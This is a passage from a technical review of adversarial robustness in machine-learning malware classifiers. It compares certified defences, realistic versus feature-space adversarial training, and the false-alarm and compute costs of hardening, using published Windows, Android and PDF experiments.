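At a deletion rate of 99.5%, 91% of test files were both correctly classified and certified against any change of 128 bytes. On the second dataset, a deletion rate of 99% reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. Developers can also make malware harder to disguise by requiring fewer votes for a malware verdict. On the first dataset, this raised the median certified change for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

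A certificate for 128 bytes has some practical value. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with a smaller change than the certificate covers. But Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the strongest attacks usually change thousands of bytes.

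RS-Del cannot easily be extended that far, because certifying 10,000 bytes by majority vote would require deleting about 99.993% of the file, leaving two or three bytes of the 33,334-byte program in the EMBER example. RS-Del may still help beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks without limiting the number of changes, and RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate against four of them. As with any test against a fixed list of attacks, other attacks might succeed more often.

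### Certificates for larger blocks

Classifying pieces of a file separately and taking a vote can certify robustness to much larger changes, provided the changes are close together. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues, does this for attacks that overwrite one block of bytes. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks do not stay within a single block. Gibert and colleagues extend the method to several blocks and to inserted content.

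Their classifier divides the file into chunks of *z* bytes, labels each one separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malware. An overwritten block of *p* bytes can touch at most this many chunks:

Δ = ⌈p / z⌉ + 1

The brackets mean rounding up. Each affected chunk can switch from a malware vote to a benign one, which reduces the malware majority by two. The verdict therefore cannot change if malware votes outnumber benign votes by at least 2Δ. This certificate is exact because it involves no random sampling.

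With chunks of 512 bytes, for example, the 33,334-byte program has 66 chunks. If 50 of them get a malware vote and 16 get a benign vote, malware leads by 34 votes and Δ can be as high as 17. The certificate then covers any single overwritten block of up to 8,192 bytes. RS-Del with a majority vote and a deletion rate of 99.5% covers at most 138 bytes.

For insertions, a preprocessing step pads the file's headers and sections to whole numbers of chunks, so that new content doesn't shift existing bytes into different chunks. An inserted chunk can add a benign vote but cannot remove a malware vote, so the majority needs to be only Δ. Appending 10,000 bytes to the example adds 20 chunks, too few to overturn a majority of 34.

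Scattered changes are much harder to certify by chunk voting. Nine separate two-byte edits could each touch two chunks, affecting 18 chunks in total, one more than the example allows. RS-Del could easily certify 18 changed bytes anywhere in a file with a strong malware vote. Attacks such as displacement, which can alter many parts of a program, may exceed both methods' limits. An attacker who can insert any amount of content can always add enough benign chunks to outvote the malicious ones.

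Another approach guarantees that an attacker cannot lower a file's score by adding features, however many they add. It requires a classifier that never treats a feature as evidence of benign software. Setting the two negative weights of the four-feature classifier to 0 meets this requirement, and the malware sample then scores 2.5 whatever the attacker adds. But the benign file (1, 0, 0, 1) now scores 1 and triggers a false alarm, because the feature that had identified it as benign no longer counts. Gibert and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in one such network as slight, while Li and colleagues consider the loss notable for this type of classifier. An attacker who can also remove features can still evade such a classifier.

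None of these certificates covers malware that an attacker has encrypted or rebuilt so thoroughly that most of its bytes differ. A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict is correct. If a classifier labels an unaltered malicious file benign, the certificate can guarantee that the classifier will keep making that mistake after small changes to the file.

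## Whether training needs realistic adversarial examples

Most of the adversarial training described so far used altered feature vectors without building files, but the attacks by Lucas and colleagues changed the programs themselves. Researchers disagree about whether the extra work of changing programs makes a classifier more robust. In this debate, a realistic attack is one that produces only realisable adversarial examples. An unrealistic attack, such as PGD or JSMA when it changes features freely, may produce feature vectors that no working program could have.

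### The case for training on working files

A feature vector that matches no working program cannot harm anyone, so it does not matter if a classifier mislabels it. Training on such vectors still has a drawback, because the same parameters have to fit every training sample. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealisable examples make the malicious and benign classes overlap artificially and force the model to fit regions of feature space where no real malware can exist.

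For example, training the four-feature classifier on the evading version (1, 1, 1, 1) turned the benign file (1, 0, 0, 1) into a false alarm. Suppose that no working program can have both the third and fourth features. The malware sample (1, 1, 0, 0) then has only three versions that run, with scores of 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The original classifier already detects all three, so the training step would have added a false alarm without stopping any attacks.

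### An experiment on Windows malware

The main evidence for this view is in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022). They tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, could protect classifiers of text, botnet traffic and Windows malware against realistic attacks.

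The malware test used 17,584 Windows files, each described by 24,222 static features. Half of the files were malicious, and half of the benign files were packed so that the model would be less likely to treat packing as a sign of malware. The classifier was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

The realistic attack, AIMED, applies ten changes to a malicious file and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising variants and alters them further. The researchers compared it with two attacks on feature vectors:

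- PGD, which they ran on a neural network trained on the same files, because a random forest has no usable gradient.
- MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that follows written rules about the features. One rule is that a file's total number of imports cannot be smaller than the number of individual import features it has. The researchers also ran a version without the rules.

They count MoEvA2 as unrealistic too, because following the rules does not guarantee that a matching file exists. For adversarial retraining, they ran each attack on the same 1,500 malware samples, added the results to the training data and retrained the forest once.

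| Examples added to the training data | Examples that satisfied the rules | Robust accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

The original forest detected 1,069 malware samples in the test set, so PGD's gain of 0.58 percentage points is about six files. Raising the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no noticeable difference. Retraining on AIMED's examples gained 19 points and raised accuracy on unaltered files from 90.6% to 91.2%.

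### Was realism the reason?

AIMED had an advantage in this comparison because it supplied both the training examples and the test examples. SLEIPNIR's networks also did very well against the attacks they were trained on, but some failed against other attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test the retrained forest against a second realistic malware attack, so the 95.24% doesn't show how it would handle one.

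They did run such a test on text. Training on examples from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, also helped against PWWS, a different synonym attack. On one set of film reviews, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 12.22% to 27.51%. Training on deliberate misspellings, which a spelling checker would catch, raised it only to 19.57%.

PGD's malware examples may also have failed because their changes were too small. To compare the attacks, the researchers defined "aggressiveness" as the distance an attack moves a sample, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified benign file. PGD averaged 0.02 and AIMED 42.26. Raising PGD's budget above 0.1 did not make its changes larger, so the forest never trained on feature changes as large as AIMED's.

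The published table probably swaps the standard deviations for AIMED and MoEvA2. It gives 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. A measure that can't be negative could not average 0.02 over a few thousand files with a standard deviation that large. If the entries are swapped, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

The attacks also changed different features. PGD altered nearly all of them, while MoEvA2 altered only the byte-frequency features. AIMED altered byte-frequency features and many of the imported-function features, including 266 features that it changed every time. The researchers compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Each of the unrealistic attacks had an average similarity of 0.39 to AIMED.

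The botnet test gave the opposite result. None of PGD's examples satisfied the rules for network traffic, such as the rule that the number of bytes must change with the number of packets. Yet networks trained on them had a robust accuracy of 100% against FENCE, a realistic gradient attack, on all three datasets, including one where the undefended network had scored 0%. PGD and FENCE moved samples in nearly the same direction, with average similarities between 0.88 and 0.97, and both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

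Satisfying the rules was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for effective training. Training on MoEvA2 examples did not help, although they satisfied all the rules, while training on PGD examples worked perfectly on the botnet data, although they broke them. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when their changes resemble those in realistic examples in direction, size and the features affected.

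### The case for feature-space attacks

Training may not need realistic examples, because Pierazzi and colleagues proved that any realisable attack must produce a feature vector that evades the classifier. For unrealistic examples to suffice, the set of perturbations allowed in training must be large enough, the training attack must search it well, and the model must be able to fit the examples the attack finds. The Windows experiment did not meet the first condition, because AIMED's changes were much larger than PGD's.

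Feature-space attacks can also be much faster than realistic ones. In the Windows experiment, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED 45.3 seconds. But MoEvA2, which also attacks feature vectors, took 36 seconds. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was only about eight times slower than PGD.

A realistic attack also makes only the changes that its designer programmed. For example, AIMED never adds an imported library, although a real attacker could. Training on AIMED gives the classifier no examples of this change, while PGD can alter the corresponding features freely. Unrealistic examples may therefore prepare a classifier for working files that the developer's own tools can't produce. In experiments by Lucas and colleagues, even a training method that broke the programs gave some robustness against attacks that kept them working.

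### Testing more than 1,000 Android models

Bostani and colleagues examined these claims in a study first published in December 2024 and later revised. They built a framework called Rubik to vary the data, features, model and training attack, and used it to train more than 1,000 models. They drew on two datasets of Android apps, one with about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018 and the other with about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. About a tenth of the apps in each were malicious.

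The apps were represented with either 10,000 of Drebin's features, nearly all of which are absent from any given app, or RAMDA's 379 features. The models were neural networks, linear support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees, built so that gradients can be computed.

They tested the hardened models with two realistic attacks, using 1,000 malicious apps that the models had already detected. PK-Greedy is the code-copying attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, which uses perfect knowledge ("PK") of the model. EvadeDroid is a black-box attack that uses only the model's output.

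The next table shows the robust accuracy of neural networks with Drebin features:

| Training attack | Tested against PK-Greedy | Tested against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy (realistic) | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| JSMA (unrealistic) | 59.3% | 48.4% |

Training on PK-Greedy protected slightly better against PK-Greedy but hardly at all against EvadeDroid. An attacker can try both attacks, so the lower figure in each row matters more, and by that measure the network trained on unrealistic examples was far more robust.

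The study describes these figures as robust accuracy gained from adversarial training, so they may leave out attacks that the network would have resisted without it. They also come from only one of the two datasets, because realistic training was too slow to run on both.

Results can also vary widely between similar models. When Bostani and colleagues raised the PGD training budget from 50 to 55 to 60 features, a decision tree's robust accuracy went from 58.1% to 18.8% to 49.2%. The neural networks in that test stayed within three points of each other, so their results are more dependable. The researchers recommend fixing the random seeds in large studies instead of repeating each experiment, which makes a result reproducible but does not show how much it depends on chance.

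### Relative robustness

Comparing robust accuracy across models can be misleading when some models were harder to attack to begin with. Bostani and colleagues therefore measure the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. If *Rᵥ* is the robust accuracy of the ordinary model and *Rₕ* that of the hardened model under the same attack and budget, both in per cent, then:

relative robustness = 100 × (Rₕ − Rᵥ) / (100 − Rᵥ)

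Suppose training raises one model's robust accuracy from 20% to 60% and another's from 70% to 85%. The gains are 40 and 15 percentage points, but both models have a relative robustness of 50%, because training stopped half of the attacks that used to succeed. If robust accuracy covers only malware the model detected before the attack, relative robustness equals the percentage reduction in the attack success rate.

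For the Windows experiment, the formula gives 80% for retraining on AIMED's examples and 2% for retraining on PGD's. The result for MoEvA2's examples is slightly negative, which means the retrained forest was easier to evade than the original.

Relative robustness helps compare training methods, but it does not measure the remaining risk. In the example above, attacks still succeed on 40% of samples against one model and 15% against the other.

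### Dense and sparse features

Adversarial training worked better with RAMDA's compact features than with Drebin's sparse ones. Bostani and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on JSMA examples for each feature set, with a different budget for each network. Against PK-Greedy, 17 of the 20 networks with RAMDA features had a relative robustness above 50%, compared with 12 of 20 with Drebin features.

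Their explanation is that training can cover more of a smaller feature space. There are about 72,000 ways to change two features out of 379, but about 50 million ways to change two out of 10,000. When the classifier uses Drebin features, an attack that adds a few features at a time is therefore much more likely to find a combination that training missed.

The feature set also affected how well training on realistic examples protected against other attacks. A linear SVM trained on EvadeDroid's examples reached 31.7% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features, but only 0.5% with Drebin features. With RAMDA features, neural networks and decision trees trained on EvadeDroid resisted both attacks well. EvadeDroid searches without gradients. Bostani and colleagues suggest that this search covers a small feature space more evenly than a gradient attack, which keeps returning to the same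 weak points.

Compact features offer little protection without adversarial training. *REPLICANT* tested a black-box attack on undefended Android classifiers, using a substitute model that matched the target's model type and features. The attack evaded classifiers using Drebin features 98.8% of the time and those using RAMDA features 92.5% of the time.

Training on examples from JSMA, one of the two unrealistic attacks, gave more robustness to realistic attacks than training on examples from the other, PGD, in 120 of 240 comparisons. JSMA was often better for neural networks, while PGD was better for linear SVMs with Drebin features. PGD's examples fool a model with higher confidence than JSMA's, so the most damaging examples were not always the best for training. This may still fit the min-max objective, because the worst example PGD finds may look nothing like what a realistic attack produces.

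### A learned attack that produces more varied examples

If the benefit of adversarial training depends on overlap with the attacker's changes, a realistic attack that finds many ways to evade should be better for training than one that keeps finding the same few. *REPLICANT* tests this with two realistic attacks that modify Android malware. Both add code from benign apps, choosing from the same 3,143 pieces, so the comparison is between search strategies. Since each piece's effect on the features is known in advance, the attacks can search in feature space while using only changes that an attacker could make to an app.

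The greedy attack, APG, also comes from Pierazzi and colleagues. It treats each app separately and picks the pieces of code that most help that app look benign. Because APG is deterministic, it tends to reuse a small group of pieces.

The other attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A neural network takes the app's current feature vector and selects a piece of code to add. In the white-box version used for training, the reward is the resulting drop in the classifier's malware score, multiplied by five. Over many attempts, the network learns a policy, which is a general rule for choosing the next change, and can apply it to new apps.

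To harden a classifier with the learned attack, the researchers ran 15 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Train a new attack policy against the current classifier.
2. Collect every distinct evading example produced while the policy is learning.
3. Add these examples to the training data, labelled as malware, and retrain the classifier.

A policy that is still learning makes many different choices, including some that a fully trained policy would not make, so it produces a wide range of examples for each app. When the researchers used a fixed amount of policy training per round, new examples ran out after five rounds, so they doubled the amount every five rounds.

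They hardened seven types of classifier with each attack and tested them on later malware. The table gives average white-box attack success rates:

| Training attack | Tested against the learned attack | Tested against the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |

On average, training on the learned attack gave better protection against both attacks, including the greedy one, which those classifiers had not been trained on. Results varied widely between models, however. The greedy attack still succeeded on every sample against a linear SVM trained on greedy examples. Without the linear SVM, the greedy attack's average success rates are much closer, at 25% after training on greedy examples and 17% after training on the learned attack. The learned attack's average success rates remain far apart, at 56% and 10% respectively.

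*REPLICANT* attributes the difference to the variety of the examples. A policy that is still training may also produce more examples, so part of the advantage could come from quantity.

### When the attacker has new tools

One of the seven classifiers in *REPLICANT* was a neural network designed by Grosse and colleagues, and Bostani and colleagues based their network on the same design. Both studies used 10,000 Drebin features and trained the network on a greedy realistic attack, but their results look contradictory. The learned attack in *REPLICANT* succeeded only 12.1% of the time against the hardened network, while Bostani and colleagues found that theirs had almost no robustness to the EvadeDroid attack.

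A likely reason is that the attacks in *REPLICANT* used the same pieces of code for training and testing, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid change apps in different ways. Bostani and colleagues also cite these differences to explain why robustness to one attack may not carry over to the other.

Another experiment in *REPLICANT* supports this explanation. The researchers trained classifiers using only half of the available pieces of code. Against classifiers trained on its own examples, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. The success rate was even higher, at 96.1%, against classifiers trained on greedy examples.

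Training on realistic examples can therefore leave a classifier almost defenceless against an attacker who can make a wider range of changes than the developer expected. The new pieces all came from real apps and met the conditions for a realisable attack. The training examples were also realisable but covered too few of the changes available to the attacker.

The changes available to an attacker can matter as much as the method used to search through them. In *REPLICANT*'s black-box tests, adding pieces of code at random evaded undefended classifiers 59.4% of the time within 20 queries, compared with 65.2% for the greedy attack and 78.8% for the learned policy.

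*REPLICANT* did not test training on unrealistic examples, so it does not show whether such examples would have protected against the missing pieces. PGD could have altered the features those pieces add, but with 10,000 features it might not have found the combinations that mattered.

### One round of retraining or several

Realistic examples can also fail when a developer retrains on them only once. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared one round of retraining with repeated rounds in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. They describe the problem as bilevel optimisation, in which the developer chooses a model while anticipating the attacker's best response. This is essentially the min-max objective, applied to a random forest and an attack that changes files.

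Their attack, MAB-malware, makes changes such as appending benign content or renaming sections, and learns from repeated queries which changes are most likely to work. After each round, the researchers added the new evading examples to all the earlier ones, retrained the forest and attacked it again. They did this separately for three families of Windows malware.

| Malware family | Evasion rate, no defence | After one round | After repeated rounds | New examples in each round |
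|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. Against DCRat, the attack found 155 new evading examples in each of three rounds, then found no more. After training on the first batch, the forest evidently recognised some of the successful changes but still missed others, as in the earlier three-feature example. Dyrmishi and colleagues got much better results from one round of retraining on AIMED's examples, so a single round may be enough for some combinations of attack and data.

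The final evasion rates are uncertain because they come from few samples. Jurečková and colleagues used only 250 malicious and 250 benign samples per family, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malware samples each. With no evasions among 50 samples, the true rate could still be around 6%. They also report that the attack needed an average of 3,118 queries to evade the final Strab model, up from 31 for the undefended one. The 3,118 figure appears to come from a single file, since the evasion rate was only 1.89%.

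The same attack was again used for both training and testing. The researchers describe the result as an equilibrium in which the attacker cannot gain by adapting further. This holds only if the attacker keeps using MAB-malware's set of changes, and the experiment on new tools in *REPLICANT* suggests that such protection can disappear quickly.

### What the two sides still disagree about

Both sides largely agree on why adversarial training works. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the training examples must resemble the attacker's in direction, size and altered features. Bostani and colleagues compared how often each feature changed during training and during an attack. In the cases they examined, highly robust models showed a large overlap between the two. The smoothness of a model's decision boundary did not reliably predict its robustness.

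Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that if unrealistic examples do not help in small numbers, they never will. Bostani and colleagues dispute this because their neural networks often became more robust as the share of adversarial examples grew. The disagreement may come from their different settings. Unrealistic examples were already helping Bostani and colleagues' networks, whereas in the Windows experiment they had no effect at any number. Adding more examples can only improve coverage of changes that an attack already makes.

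They disagree more directly about whether realistic examples are better for malware in general. The Windows experiment supports the claim that they are, but only for one forest and one attack. The Android results contradict it for neural networks with sparse features, where training on JSMA examples protected against both realistic attacks and training on PK-Greedy examples protected against only one. For neural networks with dense features, Bostani and colleagues recommend realistic examples, partly because these examples preserve performance on unmodified samples.

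The Windows experiment cannot show whether training needs realistic examples, because it changed several things at once. PGD's examples were unrealistic, but they also involved much smaller changes than AIMED's, came from a different model and entered the training data only once. A fairer test would be to train a neural network on Windows files with new PGD examples at every step, allowing changes as large as AIMED's, and then compare it with a network trained on AIMED's examples, using a realistic attack that was not used to train either.

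Until such results exist, a developer can check whether a fast feature-space attack changes the same features as a realistic one. A few hundred realistic examples are enough to show which features an attack changes and by how much. If the feature-space attack makes similar changes, it is worth trying first. If it does not, the developer can increase its perturbation budget or generate realistic examples using as many kinds of file change as possible, keeping at least one realistic attack out of training for the final test.

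## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training can make a classifier flag more benign files, and it takes far more computation than ordinary training. The new model may also miss malware that the old one detected.

### How the boundary moves towards benign files

An evasion attack usually moves malware towards benign files in feature space, because the classifier's malware score is low there. Adversarial training labels the altered vectors as malware, which shifts the decision boundary to put them on the malicious side. Benign files with similar vectors can then be misclassified as malware.

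The problem is clearest when an attack gives malware exactly the same vector as a benign file. Suppose 30 benign training files share a vector that no malware has. If an attack turns 10 malware samples into that vector, a quarter of the samples with it are malicious. The loss is then lowest when the classifier assigns the vector a 25% probability of malware, so the label stays benign. With 40 such malware samples, the loss is lowest at 57%, and all 30 benign files become false alarms. More training can't fix this, because the classifier receives identical input for both classes.

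Most networks trained with SLEIPNIR raised more false alarms, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues explain in a similar way. These networks also missed less unaltered malware, which the researchers attribute to greater confidence in regions that previously had few malicious training samples.

The share of malware in the training data can also shift the boundary. Grosse and colleagues varied this share for networks of one design, without using adversarial examples. Raising it from 10% to 50% of each training batch increased the share of benign apps flagged from 0.32% to 3.96% and reduced the share of malware missed from 17.18% to 6.37%. Adding adversarial malware without adding benign files may therefore cause more false alarms simply because it raises the share of malware. SLEIPNIR avoids this by replacing malware samples with their altered versions.

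### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

If a malware sample's perturbation set contains a benign file's vector, no classifier can resist every attack in the set and also label that file correctly. If no perturbation set contains a benign file's vector, some classifier can do both, though training may not find it.

The four-feature classifier is an example of the second case. Training it on the evading version (1, 1, 1, 1) turned the benign file (1, 0, 0, 1) into a false alarm. This error came from the training step, not from a conflict between the two goals. The benign file lacks the malware's second feature, so an attacker who can only add features can't turn the malware into this file. A classifier with weights (2, 2, 0, 0) and a bias of −3 gives all four versions of the malware a score of 1 and the benign file a score of −1.

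*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which robustness and accuracy conflict. Each sample has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label with probability *p*. It also has many weak features, each only slightly more likely to point to the right label than the wrong one.

For example, *p* could be 95%, and there could be 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The sum of the weak features then has the right sign for 99.87% of samples. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 reverses all the averages, and the sum has the right sign for only 0.13% of samples. The strong feature is too large for this attacker to reverse, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

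Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this setting, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered samples has a robust accuracy of at most:

δ · p / (1 − p)

When *p* is 95%, a model with a 1% error rate can reach at most 19% robust accuracy, whatever its type or amount of training data.

The main objection is that real data may not look like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes in several standard datasets were separated by more than twice the usual attack budgets, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist for those images. They attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods and poor generalisation. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed that training on altered samples can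 reduce clean accuracy simply because there is too little data, and that extra unlabelled data can help.

For malware, whether the trade-off is unavoidable depends on what the attacker may change. It is unavoidable if the attacker can add and remove any feature, because the attacker can then give malware the feature vector of any benign file. If the attacker can only add features, malware can match only those benign files that already have all its features. A malicious app with three very common features may match thousands of benign apps, while one with a rare combination may match none.

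### The false alarms at scale

Training with randomised rounding, which produced SLEIPNIR's most robust network, raised the false positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8%. Accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.3%, because the network also missed less malware, which made up half the test files.

In practice, benign files usually far outnumber malware. The next table applies the published rates to a million files, of which 1% are malicious.

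| | Ordinary network | Hardened network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 990,000 benign files | 81,180 | 116,820 | +35,640 |
| Malware detected, none of it altered | 9,190 | 9,430 | +240 |
| Malware detected, all of it attacked | 30 | 9,410 | +9,380 |

The last row assumes that every attacker uses the attack from training, which is the best case for the hardened network. The network then raises about four extra false alarms for each additional detection. That number rises to about 108 if 1% of the malware is adversarial, and to about 149 if nobody attacks the classifier. Whether the additional detections justify the false alarms therefore depends heavily on how common evasion attacks are.

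SLEIPNIR's more robust networks did not always have higher false positive rates. Training with BGA left the rate at 8.2%, while training with BCA raised it to 9.1%, even though the BGA network was much more robust. Training on the attack of Grosse and colleagues lowered the rate to 4.3%, but that network missed 14.0% of unaltered malware.

Both networks in the table flag too many benign files to be usable as general file scanners. Anderson and Roth's baseline model flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files, which would mean fewer than 990 false alarms here. The published figures cover only one threshold per network, so they don't show how much of the detection restored by adversarial training would remain at a similarly low false positive rate.

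SLEIPNIR's test set is also too small to measure such low rates reliably. It has 3,800 benign files, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about four false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.27%.

### Linear models lose more than deep networks

Bostani and colleagues measured performance on unaltered apps for several models and training attacks. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training.

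| Model and features | Budget | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, Drebin | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |

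With Drebin features, PGD training lowered the linear model's F1 score by 13.5 points and raised the neural network's by 0.8. The gain is probably not meaningful, since Bostani and colleagues note that the same model's F1 score can vary between runs. The linear model's larger budget does not explain the gap, because the neural network still scored 88.9 with a budget of 80, while the linear model fell to 76.2 with a budget of 65.

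F1 scores do not show whether missed malware or false alarms increased. Suppose the linear model started with equal precision and recall, and adversarial training affected only its false alarms. Among 10,000 apps, 1,000 of them malicious, it would still detect 861 malicious apps, but its false alarms would rise from 139 to 511.

With the compact RAMDA features, adversarial training was often more effective against attacks but reduced performance more on unaltered apps. The linear model lost 19.5 points on those apps at a budget of only 25 features. However, that budget is 6.6% of RAMDA's 379 features, while a budget of 100 is only 1% of the 10,000 Drebin features.

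PGD training usually lowered the score more than JSMA training did. The model is less confident when it misclassifies JSMA's examples, and a larger budget barely changes this for the linear model with RAMDA features. That model's score dropped at a budget of five features and then stayed about the same. Training on PK-Greedy, the realistic attack, lowered the score by at most two points in any row.

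### Checking two alarming figures

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that adversarial training had raised false positive rates to 85% and 67% in earlier work. The original sources only partly support the 85% figure and don't support the 67% figure.

The 85% comes from a talk about Hidost, a classifier that looks at the structure of PDF files. The attack inserted, deleted and replaced parts of malicious PDFs, using material from benign ones. Evans (2017), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives these false positive rates for the original classifier and two retrained versions:

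| Classifier | "Genome" files | Benign files from the Contagio collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| First retrained version | 78% | 30% |
| Second retrained version | 85% | 53% |

The "Genome" files are apparently the benign PDFs that supplied material for the attack. If so, the retrained classifier had learned to treat that material as a sign of malware, and the 85% false positive rate comes from the files it was most likely to misclassify. The 53% rate on the Contagio files is a better guide to ordinary use, but is still far too high for a working product.

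Grosse and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 73% to 67% after they retrained the network with 100 adversarial examples. They do not report false positive rates for their retrained networks.

### A perturbation set built on the PDF tree

Chen and colleagues tried to keep false alarms low by choosing a narrower perturbation set. A PDF file is a tree of objects, with branches for its pages, metadata and any action that runs when someone opens it. Their classifier used 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain path through the tree exists. These features belong to 42 subtrees directly under the root.

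Subtree distance counts the main subtrees that differ between two PDF files. Inserting benign pages into a malicious PDF changes only the pages subtree, so the distance is one, however many pages the attacker inserts. That subtree covers 1,195 features. A budget of 1,195 changed features would also allow the insertion, but it would let the attacker spread the changes across the whole file and imitate a benign PDF much more closely. Limiting the attacker to one subtree leaves the malware's original features in the other 41, which should make an exact match with a benign file less likely.

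Chen and colleagues also replaced the attack in the min-max objective with symbolic interval analysis, which calculates the range of values each neuron could take over all allowed versions of a file. In the four-feature classifier, for example, the score of (1, 1, 0, 0) can range from 2.5 down to −1 when the attacker may add features, so training would use −1. For a neural network, the calculated range may be too wide, but it always includes the worst case. If even the worst value in the range gives a malware label, no attack within the perturbation set can succeed. Training gives equal weight to this worst-case loss and the ordinary loss on unaltered files.

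The next table compares several networks. The two middle columns give the share of malicious test files for which interval analysis proved that no allowed change could make the network label the file benign.

| Training | False positive rate | Proven, deletions in one subtree | Proven, insertions in one subtree | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | under 1 minute |
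| Adversarial retraining, one subtree | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 7 minutes |
| Verified, one subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 84 minutes |
| Verified, one subtree or insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 84 minutes |
| Verified, insertions in up to 41 subtrees | 2.30% | 18.00% | 92.21% | 104 minutes |

The false positive rate was lowest for the narrow perturbation sets and rose to about 2% when training allowed insertions almost anywhere. Among 990,000 benign files, a rate of 2.30% would produce 17,226 more false alarms than a rate of 0.56%. Even 0.56% is eight times the ordinary network's rate and would produce 4,851 more false alarms on the same number of files. These rates are based on only 2,698 benign test files, of which the ordinary network flagged two and the one-subtree network flagged 15.

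Adversarial retraining produced fewer false alarms than verified training, but the share of malware proven to be detected despite insertions was 0%. Attacks can still fail without such a proof. When Chen and colleagues used gradients to attack the retrained network, limiting insertions to one subtree, it still detected 84.6% of the malware. The retraining examples were made by inserting or deleting whole subtrees, but an attacker can also insert any part of one.

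The low false positive rate comes with limited coverage, because the proof does not apply to larger changes. An unrestricted gradient attack on feature vectors reduced the one-subtree network's detection to 7.38%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. An evolutionary attack that checked whether each altered PDF was still malicious eventually evaded both networks with every file. The training still made evasion harder, since the attack needed up to 475 feature changes against the one-subtree network and up to 133 against the ordinary one.

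### Computing time

Bostani and colleagues generated each PGD or JSMA example in 0.002 to 0.09 seconds. Realistic attacks on Android apps normally take more than 200 seconds per example. The researchers reduced this to about one second by precomputing how each possible change to an app affects its features.

One second per example is still too slow for many experiments. Training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data). If nearly all of that time is spent generating examples, each epoch produces about 54,000 of them. PGD or JSMA could produce the same number in 2 to 81 minutes. At 200 seconds per example, generating 54,000 examples would take about four months.

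A developer also has to repeat the training while choosing a budget, a training attack and a share of adversarial samples. Bostani and colleagues spent more than six months training just over 1,000 models, at 4 to 140 hours per model. They estimate that testing every combination in their study would have required nearly 27,000 models.

### Malware that the new model no longer catches

A new model can detect more malware overall and still miss files that the old one caught. Developers call this a regression. It matters to customers who relied on the old detections, and the average detection rate can hide it.

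SLEIPNIR's ordinary network missed about 308 of 3,800 malicious test files, and the network trained with randomised rounding missed about 217. The published rates don't show how many of those 217 files the ordinary network had also missed; it could be all or none of them. The network trained on the attack of Grosse and colleagues missed about 532 files, so it must have missed at least 224 that the ordinary network had detected.

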